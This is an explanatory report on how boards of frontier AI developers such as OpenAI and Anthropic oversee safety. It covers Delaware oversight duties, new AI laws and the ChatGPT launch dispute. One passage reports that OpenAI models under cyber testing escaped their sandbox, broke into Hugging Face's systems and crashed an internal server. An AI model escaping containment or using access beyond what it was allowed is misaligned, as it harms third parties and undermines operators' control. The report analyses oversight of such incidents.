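# Non-executive directors with safety expertise at AI developers: what they oversee and what they leave to management

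## What boards, managers and safety directors do at AI companies

A non-executive director is a part-time member of a company's board who has no management job there. Large companies usually choose bankers, former officials and the heads of other firms for these seats. Some developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) also want directors who understand the technology's dangers. A safety director is a non-executive director appointed at least partly for that knowledge.

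The clearest examples are at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, chairs its Safety and Security Committee, which is made up of directors. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join the committee. Christiano researches AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

### The board and management

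Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, who act as a body. They meet, read papers, question managers, and vote. A director acting alone has no power to give an engineer orders or withdraw a product. Together, the directors appoint the chief executive and can remove them. They also set limits on management, such as an annual budget or a list of reserved matters (decisions that management may not take without the board). Between those decisions, they monitor the company's performance and whether it stays within the limits.

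Everything else falls to management, the chief executive and other officers who run the company day to day. They hire researchers, buy computing power, choose what to train, set prices and launch products. Decisions often go to the board because of their size. By late 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Managers negotiate contracts like these, but a board would normally expect to approve the largest of them, though not to hear about small changes to the Claude app.

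The board has power over the chief executive even when someone else chooses the directors. At Anthropic, an outside body of trustees called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that, under the powers in Anthropic's share prospectus, the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. They would have to elect directors willing to do it.

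Managers can also sit on boards. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, are both directors of their companies. Amodei's sister Daniela is Anthropic's president and chairs its board. When an executive chairs the board, companies often name a lead independent director to represent the outside directors. At Anthropic, that is Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix.

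An independent director is a non-executive with no tie to the company that could bias their judgement, such as a large contract or a recent job there. David Vélez, who runs the bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY, joined OpenAI's boards in July 2026. Neither works for OpenAI, so both are non-executives. But their companies are prominent enough customers that OpenAI profiles them on its website, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, sees a possible conflict of interest. OpenAI's business board can decide for itself whether such a tie compromises a director's independence.

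Boards hand much of their detailed work to committees, small groups of directors who each cover a defined subject. An important difference between committees is whether they can make decisions or only give advice. When OpenAI's board first formed the SSC in May 2024, the committee's job was to make recommendations to the full board. Its members included Altman and five of the company's technical and policy experts, among them the heads of preparedness and security (OpenAI, 2024), so managers were helping to oversee their own work. The present SSC consists of part-time directors and has powers of its own.

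A board observer may attend meetings and see the board papers but cannot vote. At OpenAI, both safety directors are observers on one of the company's two boards.

Risk managers in other industries divide responsibility in a similar way. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose that an AI developer give each risk an owner, a named person responsible for managing it. The board would oversee senior management's decisions about risk, and a separate audit function, insulated from peer pressure, would challenge those decisions. Under this scheme, a safety director does not own any risk. If the safeguards against misuse of a model in biology fail, the director asks why the owner and the owner's superiors did not prevent it, and whether the board could have known.

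### One model, from training to launch

When a company plans a new model, management decides its size, training data and computing power, and the board usually approves the budget. Campos and colleagues want the company to do much of its safety planning at this stage too. It would set a risk tolerance, for example no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It would then work out which test results signal danger and how well the safeguards must perform once a model produces those results. After training, the company would only have to take the measurements and run an open-ended search for dangers nobody had foreseen.

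That order of work suits a board because directors can debate a tolerance months before a release, rather than under deadline pressure in the final week. Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the tolerance, and in 2025 they found no AI developer that had explicitly set one of this kind.

Research leaders run the next stage, training, and decide when to start, adjust or stop it. These decisions can be important. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI paused some of its training and evaluation when a model called Astra approached the company's "critical" level of cyber capability.

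Employees often begin to use a model well before any customer does. This internal deployment includes letting the model write code or run experiments. Research and security managers normally decide who gets access and how closely to monitor its use. A director who followed only product news would not know at this stage that the model existed.

Operational decisions left to management can still lead to harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June and advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Employees made these decisions within days of each other.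 It is not public whether anyone told OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) about the earlier warnings.

Safety testing of a model overlaps with its use inside the company. Technical teams, sometimes with outside testers, measure what the model can do and try to defeat its safeguards. At OpenAI, a group of staff called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It follows the company's published safety framework, which specifies the capabilities to test for and the protection each requires.

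Management also normally decides on major releases, meaning releases of models whose capabilities or safeguards require a new safety assessment. OpenAI's directors have unusual power over these decisions, because the SSC can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* took that wording from Delaware's attorney general, who secured the commitment. Kolter testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up a model on many other occasions.

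The company then launches products based on the model, perhaps dozens over the model's life, such as a phone app, a cheaper subscription, a version for schools or a tool that reads spreadsheets. Product managers decide on most of these launches, and the chief executive decides on the largest.

A major release is a change that requires a new safety assessment, and it doesn't always coincide with a product launch. A company can release a new model to a few hundred outside researchers with no product attached, or build a hugely popular app on a model it assessed a year earlier. It can also loosen a model's safeguards without changing the model itself, so that it refuses fewer requests about hacking, for example. Customers might notice only a small change in behaviour, but this would be a major release because the company would need a new safety assessment. Publicity is therefore a poor guide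 to risk, and a director can learn little from the number of users a launch attracts about whether anyone has examined the danger.

### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since a restructuring on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation. It controls the business, OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as shareholder returns. The foundation and the company each have their own board.

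The Foundation controls the Group through special voting rights that only it holds, which let it appoint every Group director and replace them at any time. This control does not come from the size of its shareholding, which OpenAI's *Our structure* put at 26% when the restructuring closed, slightly below Microsoft's roughly 27%. Transformer reported that the Foundation alone can appoint and remove Group directors, but Not For Private Gain read the final terms as giving it a sole right to appoint and a shared right to remove. The difference would matter if someone else tried to force out a director whom the Foundation wanted to keep.

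The two boards have mostly the same members. The Foundation had eight directors after the restructuring, and seven of them, including Altman, also joined the Group board. Vélez and Vince later joined both boards, and Christiano joined only the Foundation's. If nobody has left since, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also vote at the Group. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, are the safety directors, and they attend Group meetings as observers. Christiano's appointment appears to fulfill OpenAI's promise to have a second Foundation-only director within a year of the restructuring.

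OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". Its critics answer that a nonprofit board can hardly check a business board made up of the same people. Both points have force, as the position of the two safety directors shows. They have no seat on the Group board, so they do not share its responsibility for commercial results, but they also cannot vote when it approves a budget or considers the future of its chief executive. They exercise influence through the SSC and their two votes on the Foundation board, where the other nine directors also sit on the Group board that the Foundation is supposed to oversee.

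The Group board has committees for audit and risk, for pay, and for nominations and governance. It needs no separate safety committee because the SSC, which sits at the Foundation, oversees safety and security across all of OpenAI. The boundary between the SSC's responsibilities and those of the Group's audit and risk committee is harder to tell from outside. Not For Private Gain noted that, as of September 2026, OpenAI had not publicly described how it interprets "safety and security", on which the SSC's right of approval depends.

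### Other developers

The five other developers in the table each answer to a single corporate board.

| Developer | Responsible board | Committee covering AI risk | Non-executive with AI safety expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic's own board of seven | Safety and risk committee | No AI safety specialist on the committee; one member comes from drug development |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's board | Audit and Compliance Committee, as part of general risk oversight (2025) | None known |
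| Meta | Meta's board | Audit and Risk Oversight Committee, as part of general risk oversight (2025) | None known |
| xAI | SpaceX's board | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Microsoft | Microsoft's board | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, for responsible AI (2025) | None known |

Entries marked 2025 may have changed since. Readers can check them in each company's latest proxy statement, the document a listed company sends its shareholders before they vote on directors. "Unconfirmed" means that SpaceX may or may not have such a committee or director.

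Anthropic is the closest comparison with OpenAI. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reported from Anthropic's stock-market filing that the company's safety and risk committee has two members: Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic said he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. His experience of deciding when a risky product is ready for the public is arguably closer to the board's task than a record of research would be, but it does not equip him to judge whether a test of a model's behaviour was any good.

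At Anthropic, expertise in AI safety is meant to enter one level above the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists AI safety among the fields from which the company intends to draw the trustees who elect a majority of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the trust still looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. In any case, the trustees are not present when directors question management.

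At Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, the directors who oversee AI also oversee other businesses, such as advertising, cloud computing or consumer devices. SpaceX combines AI with rockets and satellites. Its listing in June 2026 concentrated power in Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, which makes the independence of its other directors more important and harder to assume. Evidence about what safety directors do therefore comes largely from OpenAI, and may not apply to a company with one board and a controlling founder.

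Christiano's position at OpenAI shows how little time and support a safety director may have. He will keep his post as a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from anything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) describes the SSC's role as "overseeing risk management". Shortly before he joined, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the business. A part-time director in this role cannot follow every launch, and trying to would take time away from the dangerous cases. But the Hugging Face break-in grew out of tests that would not have appeared on any launch calendar. This leaves open the question of what a part-time expert must know and what can be left to others.

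## What law and public commitments require of directors

A director who gives a company a few days a month will not know most of what happens there, and the law does not require them to. The rules on what they must know come mainly from Delaware. According to the practice note *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a majority of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated there, and other jurisdictions widely follow its law. OpenAI's nonprofit and its business are both Delaware corporations, as is Anthropic. SpaceX, which owns xAI, is a Texas corporation and Microsoft is a Washington one, so Delaware cases may influence but do not bind judges in disputes about those boards.

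### What a board can leave to others

Under section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a company's business "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". The words "or under the direction of" let directors leave the running of the company to officers who answer to them, which makes part-time boards possible.

Directors still owe the company fiduciary duties, the obligations of someone who looks after other people's interests. The duty of care roughly requires directors to be informed before deciding, and the duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company's benefit. If directors meet both, courts will not normally second-guess a decision that turns out badly. This deference is called the business judgment rule, and *The Delaware Way*, an official State of Delaware guide, treats it as a central feature of the state's law.

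Section 141(e) fully protects a director who relies in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. It also protects a director who relies in good faith on outside advisers, if the company chose them with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the subject is within their expertise. A safety director can therefore accept a report from OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group on a model's hacking ability without rerunning the tests. The other directors can in turn rely on the safety committee's reports.

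Under Section 141(c), a board can also delegate most of its powers to a committee, which may consist of a single director. Delaware law would therefore allow a board to give one safety director its full authority to block a release. This may be unwise, since one person can be ill, conflicted or wrong.

### The oversight duty

Relying on reports is no defence if the board never arranged to receive any. Delaware judges developed the oversight duty for that situation, beginning with *In re Caremark* in 1996. Caremark, a health-care company, was accused of paying doctors to refer patients to it. The affair cost it about $250 million, and shareholders sued directors who seemed not to have known about the payments. Chancellor William Allen thought the claims weak and approved a settlement that paid the shareholders nothing. But he also wrote that directors could be liable for their ignorance only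 after "a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight".

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his approach in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006 and set out two ways directors can breach the duty. The first is to completely fail to set up any reporting system or controls. The second is to have a system but consciously fail to monitor it, which keeps them from learning of problems that need their attention. Cases of the second kind usually depend on whether directors knowingly ignored red flags, meaning warnings that had reached them.

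Both branches require bad faith, so shareholders have to show that the directors knew they were not doing their job or made no real attempt to do it. A director who was slow, or who helped set up a system that worked poorly, is not liable on this ground. Allen called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment.

*Stone* shows how much a board can miss without breaching the duty. Bank employees had failed to report suspicious transactions as federal law required, and the bank paid $50 million in fines. The directors still won because they had approved policies on the subject, assigned particular employees and departments to carry them out, and received periodic reports.

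The bad-faith standard makes it hard for shareholders to win an oversight case, but a director who loses one may have to pay damages personally. Most Delaware companies promise in their charters not to seek damages from directors for carelessness. They cannot make that promise for disloyalty or bad faith, and the courts treat an oversight failure as disloyalty.

Officers have an oversight duty too. In 2023, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers must watch for red flags in their own area and report them upwards. If an AI developer's head of security learns that a model has broken out of its test environment and decides not to tell the directors, the officer may have breached this duty while the directors have not. In an earlier Delaware case, *Desimone v. Barrows*, the court dismissed an oversight claim against directors because managers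 had deliberately withheld information from the audit committee.

### The ice-cream maker's board

The best guide to the first branch is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about listeria, a foodborne bacterium that can kill. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, made ice cream and little else. Chief Justice Leo Strine set out the facts as a shareholder had alleged them, because the court had to assume at that stage that they were true.

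From 2009, inspectors repeatedly found faults in Blue Bell's plants, such as condensation dripping into empty ice cream cartons. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. Managers received these results, but the minutes of the board's 2014 meetings contain no discussion of them. The directors heard about sanitation once that year, in September, when an executive told them that a recent outside audit had gone well.

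On 13 February 2015, Texas health officials notified Blue Bell of more positive listeria tests. The board met six days later and did not discuss listeria. Blue Bell began a limited recall on 23 February, and the directors first discussed the problem two days later. They left the response to management instead of holding emergency meetings. By late April the company had recalled all its products. Three people died, and Blue Bell laid off more than a third of its workforce.

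The lower court dismissed the case against the directors. Blue Bell had sanitation manuals, an outside auditor and regular government inspections, so the judge thought the shareholder's complaint was that the controls had worked badly. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, reasoning that those controls belonged to management and that obeying food regulations did not show that the board had any way of learning about food safety. The board had no committee on food safety, no schedule for discussing it, and no rule requiring managers to send it important reports.

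The directors answered that managers regularly briefed them on "operational issues". Strine gave this little weight, because managers mention operations at almost every board meeting of every company, and the oversight duty would mean nothing if that were enough. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company with essentially one product, so the board had to try to set up a system for monitoring it.

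The court in *Marchand* asked only whether the directors had tried to create an oversight system, not whether the system was good, so calling the ruling a new standard would be too strong. *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), a commentary by the law firm Jones Day, concluded that the ruling did not signal a major change. The case later settled, so no court decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith. But the ruling gave later shareholders a clearer target, the company's most important safety risk, and a Delaware judge soon applied the same reasoning to aircraft safety in the Boeing litigation.

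### What this means for product launches

In the *Caremark* opinion, Allen wrote that directors can meet their duty to stay informed without knowing every part of the business in detail. A safety director who has never heard of a new spreadsheet tool or a cheaper subscription has not breached that duty.

The board must try to set up a system that keeps it informed of the company's central risks. For a frontier developer, these would plausibly include a model that helps someone carry out a serious attack, a model that acts outside its operators' control, and the theft of a dangerous model. Directors have wide discretion over the system's design. They could ask for a report before every major release, or a quarterly report on test results with immediate notice of serious incidents, but they could not reasonably rely on managers to mention safety whenever it happened to come up.

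A list of product launches would be a poor substitute for a system for reporting safety problems to the board. Directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell could not have learned about listeria from a complete list of new flavours, because the evidence was in the factory test results. At an AI developer, the equivalent evidence is in evaluations and security logs.

The Hugging Face break-in, and the earlier warnings that OpenAI's staff had seen, show how the legal test would work. Under the first branch of the duty, a court would start by asking whether OpenAI had any rule or regular process for sending such warnings to directors. One missed report would fall well short of bad faith if it did, but having no rule or process at all would make the case uncomfortably similar to Blue Bell.

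The comparison with Blue Bell could be weaker for AI developers that have many other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on their models much as Blue Bell depended on ice cream, but directors of Alphabet and Microsoft could argue that AI safety is one important risk among several. Even so, they should find it hard to dismiss a risk of mass casualties as peripheral.

Directors' duty of oversight also distinguishes between breaking the law and taking a business risk. In the *Citigroup* case of 2009, shareholders accused the bank's directors of ignoring signs of trouble in subprime mortgages. The bank had lost billions of dollars, but Chancellor William Chandler dismissed the oversight claim, in part because the duty does not make directors answer for business risks that turn out badly. An AI developer's directors could use the same defence for a dangerous release that broke no law. Few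 laws used to cover catastrophic AI risks, but some states now require developers to follow their own safety frameworks, which weakens that defence.

### Whether expertise raises the duty

An expert director may notice things that colleagues miss. Whether this exposes the expert to more liability depends on the country and on what went wrong.

*In re Emerging Communications* (2004) is the Delaware case that should worry expert directors most. The controlling shareholder of a telephone company in the US Virgin Islands bought out the other shareholders at $10.25 a share, and the court later put the fair value at $38.05. An investment bank had advised that the price was fair, and several outside directors who voted for the deal escaped liability. But the judge, Jack Jacobs, held another outside director, Salvatore Muoio, liable. Muoio was a professional investor who knew the telecommunications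 industry, and Jacobs found that he knew or had strong reason to believe that the price was unfair. Muoio could not rely on the bank's opinion because he knew enough to see what was wrong with it.

The court held Muoio liable for approving a deal that he had good reason to think unfair. It did not say that an expert must discover more problems than other directors. In *Citigroup*, Chandler wrote that directors with special expertise do not face a higher standard of oversight merely because of that expertise.

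Expertise can make it easier to prove what a director knew. *In re Clovis Oncology* (2019) concerned a company developing a cancer drug. According to the shareholders, the board saw reports that managers were overstating the drug's success rate by counting tumour responses that the trial's rules excluded. Vice Chancellor Joseph Slights let the case proceed. He thought it reasonable to infer that the directors had understood the problem, partly because they were experts in the field.

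Suppose managers report that a new model gives little help to someone making a biological weapon, but the testers gave the model only one attempt at each task and none of the software tools its customers will have. A director from banking might rely on the report's conclusion in good faith, but a safety director who sees that the test probably understates the danger can't. They would need to question the result, ask for a better test or vote against the release. If they honestly fail to notice the flaw, however, Delaware law is unlikely to make them pay damages.

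British law is stricter on that last point. Section 174 of the Companies Act 2006 requires every director to exercise the care, skill and diligence reasonably expected of someone doing that director's job at the company. If the director has greater knowledge or experience, the standard rises to match. A safety director of a British company could therefore be negligent for missing a flaw that a diligent person with the same training would have caught. The standard still depends on the director's role, so a part-time director would not become responsible for checking every evaluation.

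In the US, listed companies must disclose whether their audit committee includes a financial expert. Under a rule the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2003, naming someone as that expert does not increase their duties or liability, or reduce anyone else's. The Commission did not want to discourage qualified people from serving.

No equivalent rule protects a person whom a company names as its AI safety expert. Such a rule would probably not have protected Muoio anyway, because his difficulty came from what he knew, not his title. A sensible rule for AI would follow the same pattern, making clear that the appointment alone adds no liability but not excusing an expert who approves something they know to be unsafe. It should also stop the other directors from treating safety as solely the expert's responsibility.

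### Public benefit corporations and nonprofits

Directors of an ordinary company have to promote its interests and those of its shareholders. If they delay a profitable model for safety reasons, they can usually justify the decision as protecting the company's long-term value. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which gives their directors more discretion. Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's charter.

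Delaware's public benefit corporation statute is more useful for protecting directors than for forcing a company to be cautious. A court will accept the balance directors strike between shareholders' profits and other interests if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not reach a decision that no sensible person would approve. Shareholders can sue over that balance, but members of the public cannot. The shareholders who sue normally need to hold at least 2% of the shares, though at some listed companies a smaller stake is enough if it is worth a set amount. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general go further than the statute by excluding shareholders' profits from the balance on safety and security questions. Directors of public benefit corporations have the same oversight duty as directors of ordinary companies.

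Directors of a nonprofit, which has no owners, have a different purpose. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that they owe the organisation care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission, according to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site. The board oversees the officers and employees rather than managing the organisation itself. One of its most important jobs is to choose and evaluate the chief executive, whom it may dismiss for not advancing the mission.

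Elon Musk's lawyer then asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because AI safety is a core part of OpenAI's mission. He thought it equally unacceptable for a chief executive to give the board incomplete or unreliable information.

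Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and his conclusions about OpenAI depended on facts that Musk's lawyer still had to prove. He was also describing customary practice, which a court would not necessarily enforce. His general account of the board's role is less controversial and fits the Delaware statute, which applies section 141 to nonprofits unless their charters provide otherwise. When Microsoft's lawyer pointed out that he knew nothing about AI technology, Schizer replied that he didn't need to know about it to evaluate a nonprofit board's responsibilities. That seems right for judging whether a review took place, but it is harder to judge whether the review was good, which is the main reason to want a safety director.

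Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano owe fiduciary duties as directors of the Foundation. Observing the Group's meetings does not normally give them the duties of Group directors as well. Safety is closer to the centre of their duty than it would be at an ordinary company, but the Foundation has no shareholders who could sue them for neglecting it. Enforcement falls mainly to the state attorneys general.

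### Rules written for AI developers

Company law applies to AI developers as it does to other companies. Over the past two years, governments have added rules specific to AI developers. Nearly all of these rules put the legal duty on the company, and only a few provisions mention the board.

The European Union has the most detailed scheme. Its AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) offers a voluntary way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

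Companies that follow the chapter have to define who is responsible for systemic risk, which broadly means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The code divides this responsibility into four parts:

| Responsibility | Who would normally hold it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages the risk | A committee of the supervisory board, such as a risk or audit committee, or another independent body |
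| Managing the risk | Executives in charge of the work that creates it, such as the head of research or product |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product development |
| Checking that the whole process is adequate | Internal audit or a similar function, with outside assurance where appropriate |

A safety director's work belongs in the first row. Product launches belong mostly in the second, with the executives responsible for the risks those launches create. A company that adopts this arrangement is presumed to have met this part of the code, though it can organise itself differently if it can justify the choice. The company also has to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, which could help a safety director more than a more senior title would.

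The EU code does not make individual directors personally liable if the arrangement fails, and it leaves companies to work out the details. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what one company's version might look like. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based it mainly on the code and gave responsibilities, resources and risk culture their own section.

California took a lighter approach. *SB 53*, which took effect in January 2026, applies most of its duties to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. It must also describe what the law firm ZwillGen summarises as "internal governance controls", but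 the company decides whether its board has any part in them.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions require a large developer to give employees who work on safety risks an anonymous channel for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law. The developer must share these reports, and its responses, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses a director or officer of wrongdoing, the developer does not have to share it with that person.

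This is a small example of a law that sends safety information to the board, but the information may not reach the people best able to understand it. At OpenAI the "developer" is presumably the business, so the law, read literally, guarantees the reports to the Group's directors but not to Kolter and Christiano. OpenAI can send them the reports anyway, and it is hard to see how the SSC could do its job well otherwise.

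New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also places its main duties on large developers. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. With such a short deadline, the state might hear of an incident before the directors do, so a board has a practical reason to agree in advance who will tell them.

Illinois's SB 315 adds safety audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) singles out this requirement among the new state laws. The duty also falls on the company here, but the board can ask to see the audit's findings. A director who learns of a serious finding and deliberately does nothing may have to answer for ignoring a red flag.

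State laws of this kind could therefore matter to directors even when they don't mention the board. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, then skips the test. Before SB 53, that might have been a broken promise or a bad business decision, but for a large developer it can now violate California law. The oversight duty is strongest when a company breaks the law on a subject central to its business, so directors would find it harder to justify having no system for learning whether the company was following its framework. This argument looks untested in court, and shareholders would still have to prove bad faith.

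### The White House accord

The clearest public commitment to board oversight, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, has no legal force. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign.

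The accord describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment. Finally, an independent board committee oversees the process. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the committee is to "receive reports from the teams operating the controls" as well as from the auditors, and to "ensure any issues identified are remediated".

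That wording requires more than Delaware law does in two respects. The committee would hear from the people who operate the controls, so the chief executive would not be its only source. At Blue Bell, by contrast, directors heard that an audit had gone well while managers had the bad test results. The committee would also have to ensure that the company fixes problems, whereas the oversight duty requires directors only to make a good-faith effort.

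The accord is much weaker in other ways. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it sets no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. It does not define an independent auditor or require companies to publish audit results. It also does not explain how the board committee should operate, or what the committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem.

It also does not require anyone on the committee to understand AI safety. Anthropic could point to its safety and risk committee, Google to Alphabet's audit committee, and OpenAI to the SSC, although the SSC sits at the Foundation rather than the business. A company could therefore keep its promise without appointing a director with safety expertise. Expert staff or advisers could supply some of that expertise, but directors who cannot follow a technical dispute will struggle to tell when management's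 answer is inadequate.

Congress may eventually make some of this compulsory. The accord leaves open turning its measures into law "over time", and Crowell & Moring report that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would cover internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation.

In the meantime, the accord could affect directors indirectly, because a committee that receives an auditor's warning can no longer claim that it never reached the board. If the committee's members knowingly ignore the warning, shareholders could use the auditor's report as evidence under the second branch of the oversight duty. Keeping the company's voluntary promise may therefore increase its directors' legal risk, so they have good reason to decide beforehand how they will respond to warnings.

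## Deciding which launches the board must hear about

Under Delaware law, a board must try to set up a reporting system, but the directors choose what it covers. The best-known dispute over that choice concerns ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022 without first telling the nonprofit board that then controlled the whole organisation. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was himself a director, so the directors he had not told were those from outside management.

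### The launch of ChatGPT

Few people at OpenAI expected much of ChatGPT. Staff described it internally as a "low-key research preview", and The Atlantic reported that many employees, including some in safety roles, did not realise it had launched. Some who did know started a betting pool on how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000. Five days after the launch, Altman announced that it had passed a million users.

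The underlying technology was not new either. Programmers had been able to build the base model, GPT-3.5, into their own software since March 2022. ChatGPT let everyone else use it through a web page.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, had joined the board in 2021. In May 2024, six months after she and three other directors had dismissed Altman and he had returned, she disclosed on a podcast that the board had "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She said that Altman had withheld information for years, with the launch as one example, and that he always had an innocent-sounding explanation. OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment.

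Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board after the dismissal, replied to Toner and her former colleague Tasha McCauley in The Economist. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. They said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of nearly daily contact. They also cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers had conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. The lawyers concluded that the old board had not dismissed him over concerns about product safety or security.

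That finding explains why the directors dismissed Altman in 2023 but does not address what he should have told them in 2022. Taylor and Summers argued that the launch itself had been modest, but they did not claim that the board had known about it.

The subject came up again under oath in *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of enriching themselves and breaking a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that in May 2026 an advisory jury found he had sued too late and the judge dismissed his claims. The court therefore never ruled on whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the nonprofit's mission.

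Three former directors testified about ChatGPT's launch. Toner added in a video deposition that she first heard of ChatGPT when an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew about it, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. She also saw screenshots on Twitter. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in their live coverage of the trial that she was not surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things". She took it as a sign that Altman had little interest in helping the board oversee the company. Local News Matters instead linked her remark to the release of "ChatGPT-4", which may be an error or may mean that something similar happened twice.

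McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had been a director since 2018, also testified that Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch. But she was more worried about the board's information in general. She told the court that the directors' job was to oversee the for-profit business and that they had little confidence in what they were hearing about it, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

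Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, said the "entire board" had voiced "extreme concern" that something so big had happened without any communication with them. Lopatto and Field (2026) reported that the subject later came up at a board meeting.

Zilis is not a neutral witness. *How a mother of Elon Musk's children became a key witness* (Gold, 2026) and Local News Matters report that she has four children with Musk, has held senior jobs at his companies and was originally his co-plaintiff. OpenAI's lawyer pointed out several differences between her answers in court and her earlier deposition. Toner and McCauley had voted to dismiss Altman, so they too had a reason to stress his failings. Still, Zilis had voted for the Microsoft investment that Musk was attacking, and all three described the launch in much the same way. OpenAI does not appear to have disputed the basic fact that Altman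 did not tell them.

### Whether the board needed to know

Altman's defenders can make a good case that the ChatGPT launch was a matter for management, like most product launches. People had been using software built on GPT-3.5 for months, and the staff who knew about the new web page expected it to draw a modest audience. Given what managers knew the day before, the launch looked like many others that nobody would take to a board. It is unfair to judge the decision by ChatGPT's later fame.

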